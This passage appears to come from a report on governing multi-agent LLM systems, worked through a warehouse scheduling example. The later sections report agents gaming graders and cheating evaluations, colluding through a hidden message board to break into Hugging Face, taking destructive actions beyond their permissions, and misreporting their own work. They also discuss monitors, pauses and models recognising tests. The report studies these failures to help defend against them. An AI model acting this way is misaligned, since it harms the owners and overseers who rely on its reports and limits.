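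A simple contract can also remove the double-booking dilemma between suppliers A and B. Suppose a firm that books double must pay the other firm 3. With the payoffs used for the dilemma earlier, the table becomes:

| | B books what it needs | B books double |
|---|---|---|
| **A books what it needs** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A books double** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now does better by booking only what it needs, whatever the other does. The payment has to be more than 2, the amount a firm would otherwise gain by cheating an honest partner. If the operator detects only half of the double bookings, the payment has to be more than 4, so that the expected payment is still more than 2. The operator can set the payment without predicting how often either agent will be tempted.

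*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves a general version for agents that can voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward. If the agents can observe the whole situation and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium in which they would carry out their threats gives the highest possible total reward. The warehouse firms cannot observe the whole situation because they do not see one another's stock or instructions, so their contracts can depend only on facts that both sides can verify, such as a lorry's arrival time.

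Prescribing every agent's actions is harder than attaching payments to a few actions. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) explains that a contract over joint actions has to cover every combination of actions in every state. If four scheduling agents can each choose one of 20 slots, there are 160,000 combinations for a single morning.

The suppliers could also use a mediator, a program that publishes its whole plan in advance and then acts for any agent that delegates its decision. If both suppliers delegate their bookings, the mediator books what each needs. If only one does, the mediator books double for that supplier. When the other supplier delegates, a supplier gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by booking for itself. Delegating is never worse than booking for oneself in this game, but the suppliers must trust the mediator to follow its plan. In *CoopEval*,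 contracts and mediators produced more cooperation between capable models than repetition or reputation did.

Both instruments can work just as well for a cartel. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of their mechanisms can sustain outcomes that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. Two repair firms that agree to charge a high price reach such an outcome, because the warehouse operator that pays it is not a player. The operator should therefore enforce only contracts that it has registered, and refuse to register agreements on price.

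### Norms, shared forums and arbitration

Some expectations, such as taking no more of the cold room than a firm needs, are too general for a contract. Reid and colleagues draw on studies that found communities can preserve shared resources, such as pastures and fisheries, with monitoring, enforceable quotas, and penalties that grow with repeated offences. In the warehouses, a firm might lose one slot after its first offence, lose its priority for a week after its second, and need a person to approve all its bookings after its third. Small early penalties matter when nobody can be sure whether a breach was an accident.

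Someone has to enforce such norms by imposing penalties. Each firm would rather let the others punish cheats, and agents that punish cheats themselves may start a feud like the one over the codebase. Leaving enforcement to the agents is also risky when they are alike, because they may all defect at once, as they did in the same round of an Anthropic experiment. The operator is a better enforcer, but its penalties have to affect the firm, since dismissal does not deter an agent and an agent cannot pay a fine.

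A shared forum lets agents publish conventions, warn one another and report problems. It works only if agents are willing to follow what they read and can tell a checked fact from a rumour. In mid-2025, agents in AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file named after the list, which the others took as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who created the file and from what source would have made the mistake easier to spot.

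A forum can also spread harmful knowledge. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents used attacks that others had posted on their improvised message board. Anderson writes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. The operator can reduce this risk by reading the forum, limiting what agents may post, and giving them a separate way to reach a person.

When two firms both believe they are right, they need an arbiter. They have to name one in advance, agree on what counts as evidence, and agree on a way to enforce the decision. Arbitration often fails because the goods have left or spoiled by the time people have heard both sides. An LLM judge is faster, but it may make the same errors as an agent built on a similar model, so appeals should go to a person. Two firms may also use the same word differently. If "deadline" means the lorry's arrival to one firm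 and the end of unloading to the other, both agents can show that they kept the agreement.

### Who can apply which rules

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two of their agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules that they write together or a platform sets for them. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents and no authority covers them all. The table applies these tiers to the six instruments.

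| Instrument | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The organisation issues it | The members share a system for issuing and checking it | Volunteers adopt a standard that nobody can impose |
| Reputation | Seldom necessary, since the organisation knows its agents | The platform or the members keep a common record | Voluntary registries keep records that fake identities can distort |
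| Binding agreements | The organisation can give orders instead | The common system enforces them | Only partners that use the same enforcement system can make them |
| Norms with sanctions | The organisation restricts or shuts down an agent | The platform or the members fine or suspend a firm | Each organisation can only refuse to deal |
| Arbitration | A manager decides | An arbiter named in the agreement decides | Courts may decide, if somebody can identify the owner |
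| Shared forum | The organisation runs and moderates it | The platform or the members run and moderate it | Anyone can open one, and nobody answers for all of them |

Anthropic's codebase conflict could easily fit the first column, for instance if three managers at one company each gave an agent different instructions. The company could prevent the conflict by having one person approve all changes to the program. The warehouse network belongs in the second column because the operator can make its rules a condition of using the bays.

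Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think it controls its whole system when a supplier or customer is already using an agent to communicate with it. If an unknown customer's agent can write to the warehouse booking system, that part of the operator's system is an open environment, regardless of what the nine firms have signed.

Reid and colleagues advise treating every partner in an open environment as potentially hostile. An organisation can limit its agent to a few harmless actions, or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal mainly with others that do the same. Technical standards for identity already exist, but there is no widely trusted issuer comparable to Let's Encrypt, the free service that made secure certificates nearly universal on websites. No single company has the standing or the money to create one for agents, so a firm whose agents depend on reputation or enforceable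 contracts should for now keep those agents within the first two tiers.

### Contradictory orders in the warehouse

At 7:50 one morning, a maintenance firm orders its repair agent to stop conveyor two from 8:00 until 10:00 for an overdue brake check. At 7:55, a supplier orders its scheduling agent to unload 24 pallets of chilled food using the same conveyor by 9:00. Both orders are legitimate, and neither agent knows about the other's order. The table traces what might happen if both agents can start and stop the conveyor.

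| Time | Without an arbitration rule | With an arbitration rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The repair agent stops the conveyor. | The repair agent stops the conveyor. |
| 8:05 | The scheduling agent takes this for a fault and restarts it. | The scheduling agent tries to restart it. The control system detects the conflict, keeps the conveyor stopped and accepts no more commands from either agent. |
| 8:10 | The repair agent stops it again and cancels the supplier's booking. | Each agent submits its order, the name of the person who gave it, and its deadline. |
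| 8:15 | The scheduling agent books the two other conveyors as insurance. | The system applies a published ranking, with safety work first and perishable goods second. The brake check goes ahead, and the pallets get the next place on conveyor three. |
| 9:30 | The food is getting warm, nobody has checked the brake, and two more suppliers are waiting. | The pallets are in the cold room, half an hour late, and the technician is finishing the check. |
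| Next week | The firms argue, each with records that support its own agent. | The maintenance firm pays a fixed fee for the short notice. Either firm may appeal to a person, who can change the payment. |

The rule keeps the conveyor stopped during a dispute because a technician might have a hand in the machine when it restarts. The safe default depends on the equipment. The cold room's cooling system, for example, would keep running.

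The rule would have worked the same way if the supplier's agent had misread its order, or if the maintenance firm had wanted to obstruct a competitor's customer, so the operator did not have to foresee either case. It did need several things in place beforehand: reliable identities, a control system that the agents cannot override, a ranking that the firms accepted before they knew whom it would favour, and a duty manager for cases the ranking does not cover. The firms also have to tell their agents that following a ruling counts as following orders. Otherwise an agent must either disobey the arbiter or, like the losers of the tournament, give up its task on its own authority.

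Agents will learn what the ranking rewards. If safety work always ranks first, a firm's agent may describe every repair as urgent. The operator can inspect a sample of these claims and charge for false ones, but a heavy charge could discourage an agent from reporting a real danger that it cannot prove. A better rule would charge only for claims that the agent had no grounds to make, and not for mistaken warnings backed by honest evidence.

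## Preparing to notice, contain and recover from surprises

Firms can write rules only for problems that somebody has imagined, and the warehouse network will eventually do something as odd as the $24 million textbook. The operator can still limit the harm, because very different causes do damage through the same few actions: spending money, sending messages, changing records, moving goods or occupying a machine. A daily cap on a purchasing agent's spending limits the loss from a misread order, a software fault or a fraud, even if nobody identifies the cause.

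The harm also depends on how long a fault lasts. Suppose a fault costs £400 an hour, and staff take six hours to notice it, one to stop it and three to restore normal service. The loss over those ten hours is £4,000. Noticing the fault in three hours would save £1,200, and a limit that halved the hourly cost would save £2,000.

### Four meanings of resilience

Engineers use the word "resilience" for several abilities. Woods (2015), a founder of resilience engineering, sorted them into four: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability.

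Rebound is the return to normal after a disruption. If the shared calendar fails at eight o'clock and the yard is unloading at its usual pace again by ten, the network has rebounded. The effort it takes matters too. In *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), two designs for simulated household robots each completed about 56% of their tasks, but one needed 4.8 times as much effort to recover.

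Spare stock makes the network robust. As Psych Safety's *Resilience is a Verb* points out in a summary of Woods's work, robustness applies to disturbances that engineers anticipated.

Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to extend what it can handle when a surprise reaches the limits of its plan. For example, if lorries fill every bay, the scheduling agents might ask the operator to let others queue in the staff car park.

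Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over years, as both the surprises and the system change. A network lacks it if it copes only because one duty manager understands every firm's agents, since she will eventually retire. The network is more likely to keep adapting if it trains her successors and revises its rules as firms replace their agents.

### Stretching beyond the plan

Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness, the tendency to collapse just beyond the conditions a system was built for. Suppose the warehouses can normally unload 60 lorries by noon, or 66 if they also use the bays they keep free. A closed motorway then reopens and 90 lorries arrive at once. The table compares two networks, using invented figures.

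| Lorries that arrive | Unloaded by noon, brittle network | Unloaded by noon, network that can stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 75 | 45 | 64 |
| 90 | 20 | 60 |

In the brittle network, scheduling agents that find no free slot cancel, rebook and send their lorries to another warehouse, until the queues block the yard. In the other network, the duty manager suspends slot trading, opens the car park and borrows a crew from the quietest warehouse. The extra lorries wait until the afternoon, but traffic keeps moving through the yard. A trial with up to 66 lorries would show no difference between the two networks.

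The network needs a warning before its capacity runs out if it is to stretch in time. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) lists anticipation among the abilities that make up resilience. People who anticipate see signs of developing trouble and begin to adapt early. A useful sign here is how fast the free slots are filling. If 20 are left and the number falls by five every ten minutes, the yard will be full in 40 minutes. A manager who needs half an hour to fetch another crew has ten minutes to decide.

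The network also needs resources with more than one use and someone with the authority to redirect them. A crew that can both drive forklifts and check paperwork helps in more kinds of emergency than a second calendar server. The nine firms have to agree beforehand that the manager may move another firm's crew, because they will not settle it while 90 lorries wait. All of this looks wasteful in a month without surprises, and according to Psych Safety, organisations routinely cut such capacity to become more efficient.

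LLM agents can help a network adapt because they can handle requests that no programmer foresaw. But an agent whose usual approach is blocked may look for another and misjudge which alternatives are acceptable. The operator therefore needs some limits, such as the cap on cold-room bookings, that stay in force even when the manager suspends the ordinary rules.

### Limits, reversible actions and timeouts

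A live experiment from February 2026 shows the kinds of failure such limits have to contain. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM agents email accounts, a chat server, stored memory and wide control over their own computers. Over two weeks, some of the twenty AI researchers taking part made ordinary requests of the agents, and others tried to make them fail. The set-up went against the security advice of the software's developers, who do not intend the software for several users at once. The experiment therefore shows that certain failures can happen, but gives little evidence of how often they would.

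Spending limits cap the money, storage and computing that agents can use, just as rate limits cap their actions. In one case, a single outsider's messages overloaded an email server, while agents kept adding to files about her and did not tell their owner. A storage quota for each outsider would probably have kept the server running. In another case, two agents were told to answer each other's messages and did so for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves. A cap on messages would have ended it sooner, although the only harm was wasted computing.

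Limits can delay honest agents on busy days, and a limit that takes effect halfway through a job can leave goods paid for but no lorry booked. Individual limits also add up. If each of the five purchasing agents may spend £20,000 a day, together they can lose £100,000 in a day, so the group needs its own limit. But a shared limit gives every agent a reason to spend early, before the others use it up, which recreates the commons problem.

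One agent in the experiment had agreed to keep an outsider's secret but had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its whole email program, which its owner then had to reinstall by hand. The agent had asked for confirmation first, but it asked the outsider instead of its owner. A rule that only the owner can approve an irreversible step would have prevented the damage, and a checkpoint, a saved state to which the system can return, would have made the repair quick. Checkpoints stored beyond the agent's reach would also have helped when an impostor persuaded the same agent to erase its memory files.

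Checkpoints take up storage, and holding an order open so that a buyer can cancel it delays the seller. Restoring one agent can also leave its records inconsistent with those of the other agents. If a purchasing agent orders 40 pallets at 8:20 and the operator then restores it to its 8:00 state, the agent has no record of the order and may place it again. The operator has to compare the restored agent's records with its partners' before letting it act.

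Timeouts end a job, or the wait for an answer, after a fixed period. When a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file, the agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that it had finished the setup. An expiry time on every background job would have stopped both. However, timeouts also end slow work that is going well.

Agents that retry after a timeout can turn a slowdown into a breakdown. Suppose the shared calendar can answer 20 requests a minute and the twelve agents each send one a minute. If a fault cuts its capacity to ten and each agent retries twice, the calendar receives up to 36 requests a minute and falls further behind. Agents should wait a random, increasing time between attempts. Each order should also have its own number, so that the seller can recognise a repeat.

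### Isolation, reduced service and handover

Isolating an agent means cutting off its messages and permissions while keeping its records for inspection. This stops the agent from doing further harm, but it also stops its useful work, and someone else has to take over its commitments. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, an owner saw two of his agents replying to each other, mistook this for an endless loop and shut one down. A person had in fact been prompting them every few messages. Suspending the agent's messages for ten minutes would have given the owner time to find this out.

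Automatic isolation can also stop every agent at once. If a detector wrongly flags each of twelve agents on 1% of days and the errors are independent, it will flag two or more on only about 0.6% of days. But if all twelve run on the same model and an update changes how they word their messages, the detector may flag all of them on the same morning and stop the yard. The operator could let the detector isolate up to two agents automatically and require a different response if it flags more.

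That response could be a safe reduced mode, a simpler way of working that the firms agreed on in advance. In the warehouses, each firm would get fixed slots from a printed timetable, medicines and chilled food would go first, and purchasing agents could only repeat last week's orders. In the experiment, a researcher with a genuine complaint about privacy pressed one agent for larger and larger concessions, until it agreed to leave the server and refused to serve people who had nothing to do with the dispute. With a reduced mode, the agent could have stopped making concessions and kept serving everyone else.

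Reduced service earns less. Staff also have to practise using the timetable and keep it up to date, because an old one may send lorries to a bay that no longer exists. Switching modes is also risky, because agents that still trade slots will clash with agents that follow the timetable. Bringing all twelve agents back at once could release a morning's delayed bookings together, so the operator should bring them back a few at a time.

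Handover to a person helps when a case needs judgement, but something has to trigger it. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level two on a scale of autonomy, which means they can carry out defined parts of a task. An agent at level three can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over control. The agents in the study often asked for instructions about routine matters, even when told to act independently, but failed to consult their owners before some of the most damaging steps. Handover should therefore also have outside triggers, such as an irreversible action, a request from an unknown person or a limit the agent has just reached.

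The operator has to pay a duty manager who often has little to do, and a manager who has approved a hundred harmless requests may approve the next without reading it. A surprise can also produce too many handovers at once. If twelve agents each refer a case at the same time and the manager spends five minutes on each, the last case waits 55 minutes. Agents need a safe default action while they wait, and the manager needs to see the most urgent case first.

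Reviews of incidents should rely on independent records, because an agent's own account may be wrong. The agent that reset its email program reported that it had deleted the secret, but its owner found the email still in the provider's mailbox. Reviews take time, and firms may have to reveal records they would rather keep private. Reviews can also cause problems if each incident leads to another narrow rule, until the rules conflict or nobody can follow them all. Punishing whoever reports a mistake discourages reporting, which leaves less information for the next review.

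### When the failure belongs to the group

Most of these measures act on one agent at a time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though meant to work separately, show how a group can get around them. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the coordination. Agents left when they finished their runs or used up their token budgets, but this did not end the joint effort because their notes stayed on the improvised message board, where new agents could pick up the work.

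In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents brought down the software store that held the board. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the store. Rebuilding it accidentally erased the board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July, before OpenAI had understood the problem, the agents had made another board by a different method.

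The agents also had no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI now rewards models in training for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A purchasing agent should likewise be able to report that nobody has the goods, without incurring a penalty that makes it keep searching.

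Checks on individual agents might have caught the incident, but OpenAI's monitors of agents' written reasoning were not running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI has refined its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Anderson argues that a group may lack the safety properties of its members, and each agent's part of a harmful job can look harmless, so it makes sense to monitor the places that agents share as well. In the warehouses, the operator could look for long messages in calendar fields meant for lorry numbers, or for agents that keep reading entries unrelated to their own deliveries.

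Noticing a problem helps only if someone can act on it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems and shared their solutions. After about an hour they had correctly solved 37. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get false solutions to the other 34 accepted. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and objected, and several reported the flaw through a feedback channel, but no person was monitoring it. The objectors could not remove false solutions or suspend the agents that cheated.

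OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That could be too slow, since the cheating in the DeepMind experiment was over in 27 minutes. Groups of agents that act this quickly should be paused automatically, before anyone investigates, and OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. Pauses can delay development, however. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models after the breach, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

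### Monitoring uncertainty while the system runs

One possible trigger for an automatic pause is uncertainty in the agents' own output. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) tests this on four agents that model insurance risk. One prepares the data, one builds the model, one reviews the work and one explains the result.

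An LLM assigns a probability to every token it writes. For an output of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, the monitor computes

q = exp((log p₁ + … + log p_L)/L).

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a q of about 0.71. This measures how likely the wording was, and a fluent mistake can score well, so the monitor uses trial runs to convert q into an estimated chance that the agent completed its task. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which steps depend on which with probabilities attached, then combines the estimates. The whole job can succeed only if the model, its review and the explanation all do. In one example most steps had a certainty of around 80%, but the job as a whole had only 55%. (Three independent steps at 80% would give 51%.)

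The test used three small models, with 10 runs on good data and 20 on data the researchers had altered, mostly by introducing errors.

| Model behind the agents | Certainty, good data | Certainty, altered data | Problems the agents detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 73% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 58% | 90% |

The certainty score barely changed when the data changed, and the most confident model detected the fewest problems. But the score responded to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. It was 87% when every agent had a low temperature and 43% when one had a very high temperature. The monitor therefore seems much better at tracking how settled the agents' wording is than whether their work is right. Custers and Aslansefat present it as a proof of concept, not as evidence of correctness. It also leaves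 out feedback loops and repeated revisions, which are common in groups of agents.

A score of this kind can also miss a disagreement between two confident agents. In *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, Zhang, Yue and He (2026) give an example from heart scans, where a general agent may treat 140 beats a minute as an emergency while a paediatric agent treats it as normal for a newborn. They propose that a system record each uncertainty and track it through detection, diagnosis, mitigation and resolution. The proposal is still largely a plan, but a record that two agents disagree about what "urgent" means would be more useful to a duty manager than a percentage, because she could use it to decide whom to call.

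### Automatic recovery

Once a monitor has found a faulty agent, software can also replace it. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) routes every agent's messages through a small program called a proxy. If the agent does not answer in time, the proxy requests a replacement from a separate meta-agent. Otherwise, the proxy checks the agent's work against the role's requirements, usually from the viewpoint of another agent in the group. Work that fails goes back to the agent with comments, and after too many failures the meta-agent creates a new agent with a revised role description while the rest of the group keeps working.

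The researchers shut agents down at random, corrupted their instructions and corrupted their outputs. The table shows the share of tasks the systems completed when no faults were introduced and when all three kinds were introduced at once. All the systems ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model.

| Task | MA-Mesh, no faults | MA-Mesh, all faults | Best other system, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
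| Desktop software | 75% | 66% | 26% |
| Web software | 60% | 50% | 18% |
| Research with tools | 33% | 24% | 8% |
| Science questions | 68% | 61% | 23% |

On web software with all the faults, removing the peer checks cut the result from 50% to 18%, and not replacing agents cut it to 4%. Peer checks alone cannot help an agent that has stopped running. MA-Mesh also completed 56% to 61% of tasks on a cloud testbed with overloaded processors, slow disks and poor network connections, more than either of the two systems compared with it there.

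Checking and replacing agents accounted for about a third of MA-Mesh's cost (5.5 of 17 cents per task) and about a sixth of its running time. Its proxies detected every agent that had been shut down but missed 2% to 25% of those with corrupted outputs, depending on the task. The detection measure does not count healthy agents that a proxy wrongly flagged, so it does not show how often the system would replace an agent unnecessarily.

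The faults came from a fixed list, with three trials for each condition, so the results are weak evidence about surprises that nobody has listed. Lee and colleagues also assume that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail, but in a real network a failure in these shared parts could affect every agent. Replacement works best for an agent that has crashed. If all the agents share a mistaken belief, a new agent on the same model may well share it, and its peers may approve its work. In the warehouses, a supplier would have to let the operator's software replace its agent, then honour whatever the replacement had agreed to by noon.

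## Testing with partners and situations the agents have not met

The warehouse agents may work well together for three months only because they share private conventions that a replacement would not know. They may also have fixed habits that happen to suit the current group.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how a fixed habit can look like cooperation. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds, contributing 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in every round. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise they all lose their savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p), so contributing is better for the group when p is above one half. At p = 0.9, meeting the target leaves each player with 20 instead of an expected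 4, but at p = 0.1 it leaves 20 instead of an expected 36.

The researchers first formed groups from six copies of the same commercial model. Four of the five models paid roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also paid when the risk was zero. A group that always pays exactly the equal share never misses the target, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counts successes. But at a risk of p = 0.1, it gives up 44% of what it could have expected to keep.

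The habit became clear when the partners changed. A model playing with five scripted partners that never pay cannot reach the target alone, and if the five always pay 4, the group reaches it without the model's help. The best reply in both cases is to pay nothing, but none of the models did so consistently. Two kept paying after the outcome could no longer change. The five models tested are ones that a firm might run in large numbers, and the strongest models may adapt better.

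Machine learning developers usually test a system on cases they held out of training. For a group of agents, the cases to hold out are partners and situations.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. It divided each test into a substrate (the map, the objects and the rules) and a background population (the other agents). A substrate with a particular background population is called a scenario. New tests were quick to produce because changing the partners turns an existing game into a different task, whereas programming a new game is slow. The researchers made about 85 scenarios from 21 substrates.

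Designers could train their agents in a substrate for as long as they liked, but never with the background population. The researchers built that population by rewarding agents for particular behaviours and joining the behaviours with simple code. In one game, players earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. One background agent cleaned only when others were cleaning. The researchers ran 10 to 30 trial games to check that such agents behaved as intended.

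In Leibo and colleagues' example, a maker of self-driving cars does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The protocol tests both cases. The agents under test outnumber the background agents in resident mode and are the minority in visitor mode. For the four scheduling agents in the warehouses, a resident test could use three copies of a new agent and one stranger, and a visitor test could use one new agent and three strangers.

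Resident mode shows whether cooperation among the tested agents survives a minority that behaves differently, such as a stranger that double-books. Visitor mode shows whether an agent notices and adapts to local customs, for instance by giving way to chilled food. The score in both modes is the average payoff of the tested agents alone, so a visitor that cheats its hosts can score well. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how much the background agents earn and how equally they share it.

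In a third test mode, every player is a copy of one agent. This revealed specialization that ordinary tests had missed. In a chemistry game, one training method did well in ordinary tests but badly in this mode, because some of its agents had learned roles that relied on others to do the rest of the work.

The tests also showed that training agents for the group's total reward can make them do worse with strangers. In two coordination games, agents trained this way did about as well among themselves as agents trained for their own reward, but with strangers they scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In the river game, however, only agents trained for the group's reward did clearly better than random play.

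*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) still assumed that agents already know the substrate, and a later contest showed the weakness of this assumption. Twenty-three teams submitted agents, which the organisers tested in 51 hidden scenarios. In *Beyond the high score* (2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues estimated each entry's abilities from its successes and failures. In a simple model of this kind, the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(d − c)), where c is the agent's ability and d is how much of that ability the scenario demands. An agent with an ability of 1 succeeds 73% of the time when the demand is 0 and 27% when it is 2, so its average success rate depends heavily on the proportion of easy scenarios in the test.

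The leading entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating. Hiding the partners could not prevent entrants from hard-coding rules for particular substrates, which the organisers say the winner did.

### The Concordia contest

A 2024 contest at the NeurIPS machine learning conference extended the protocol to LLM agents and hid more from the designers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results. The contest used Concordia, software that simulates social situations in ordinary language. Agents write what they want to do, and a "game master" program determines what happens. The contest included five kinds of situation.

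| Situation | What the agents have to do |
|---|---|
| Reality show | Talk, then choose moves in a series of short dilemmas |
| Pub coordination | Meet friends who prefer different pubs, some of which may be closed |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labour action | Strike together for higher wages, or work and earn today's wage |
| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages that raiders threaten |

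For two months, teams could test their agents once a day in public scenarios and see the score. The organisers then tested the final versions in 14 hidden scenarios, with a different time, place and number of players, and with partners the teams had never seen. Smith and colleagues call this a veil of ignorance. The veil was only partial, because the same five kinds of situation appeared in both phases.

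All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed only on the code around it. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five entries were clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled the situations with the abilities they seemed to require. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The last label covers enforcing norms, such as penalising an agent that cheats. The best entries differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion, and the worst entries were poor at enforcing norms. The estimated drop for persuasion is hard to interpret, though, because the organisers' description applies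 that label to every kind of situation except haggling, which may have been easier for other reasons.

The organisers ranked the entries by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a player gains more points for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The top five entries and the baseline then played one another in a final cross-play round.

| Agent's main idea | Elo in hidden scenarios | Elo in final cross-play |
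|---|---|---|
| Look for common ground while keeping track of its own profit | 1564 | 1561 |
| Build a model of the situation and the other agents | 1577 | 1538 |
| Choose the action with the smallest expected loss | 1562 | 1533 |
| Model others' thinking and avoid risk | 1566 | 1476 |
| Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |
| Pick one of several "expert" personalities to suit the opponents | 1588 | 1433 |

The agent that led in the hidden scenarios came last by Elo when its partners were the other finalists, although three rankings based on voting rules put it fourth. It had led the eventual winner by only 24 points in the hidden scenarios, which on the usual Elo scale means finishing ahead about 53% of the time. The winner's 128-point lead in cross-play corresponds to about 68%. Performance in mixed-motive games can be measured only relative to a population, as Tewolde and colleagues note, so a ranking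 is of little use without a list of the partners.

Resident mode has its own weakness, because the tested agents are alike and may treat each other differently from other partners. Two entries tried to detect copies or likely allies and change their behaviour towards them. They ranked only 20th and 23rd by Elo, but a stronger model might do this better. Similarity can also make coordination harder. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that models could use the knowledge that their partner was a copy when both had to choose the same action, but tended to make the same choice even when they had to take different roles, since nothing settled which copy should give way.

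Several teams reported much higher scores in the public scenarios than in the hidden ones, which suggests overfitting. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to produce relevant text. It is now so much weaker than current models that the average score of 0.426 is useful mainly as an example of how to score a contest.

### Results with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole contest with recent models, but several studies from 2026 use parts of the protocol. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games against fixed strategies, copies of themselves and one another. The models were similarly good at coordination, but they cooperated at rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

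Cooperation rates changed sharply between model versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A firm that upgrades its agent's model therefore cannot rely on tests of the old one. Test length also matters. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. A test that stopped after nine rounds would have missed this difference.

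In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions, each built on a simple game. Pairs of different models scored 6 points lower on average than pairs of copies of the same model, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. Such a comparison needs more than one unfamiliar partner, because the results of individual pairings in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) varied with both the partner and the layout of the game.

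### The case against simulated dilemmas

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that good behaviour in simulated dilemmas gives little reason to expect it elsewhere. The standard games are too simple. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has two moves, while a scheduling agent can delay, bargain, mislead a partner or call a manager. But in a richer simulation, a bad result may come from poor reasoning rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

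Behaviour also depends on how a prompt presents the game. When Cobben and colleagues presented Prisoner's Dilemmas as stories, both models cooperated in 47% of them. When they gave only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time. In coordination games, shuffling the order of the options lowered scores by 10.5 points on average, because many models had been choosing the first one. A warehouse test that always lists the eight o'clock slot first could produce agreement for the same reason.

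The classic games appear in the text that models learn from, so a model may give the textbook answer without acting on it elsewhere. Huynh and colleagues found that several models correctly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, yet their contributions hardly changed. Tilli adds that an agent may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goal, in which case its cooperation could disappear as it becomes more capable.

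Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Artificial dilemmas are easy to recognise because they look unlike ordinary work. In GT-HarmBench, another model checked samples of ten models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. These signs appeared in 0.34% of samples on average, and no model exceeded 2%. This is encouraging for tests that use realistic stories, but a model could recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

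### Measuring one property at a time

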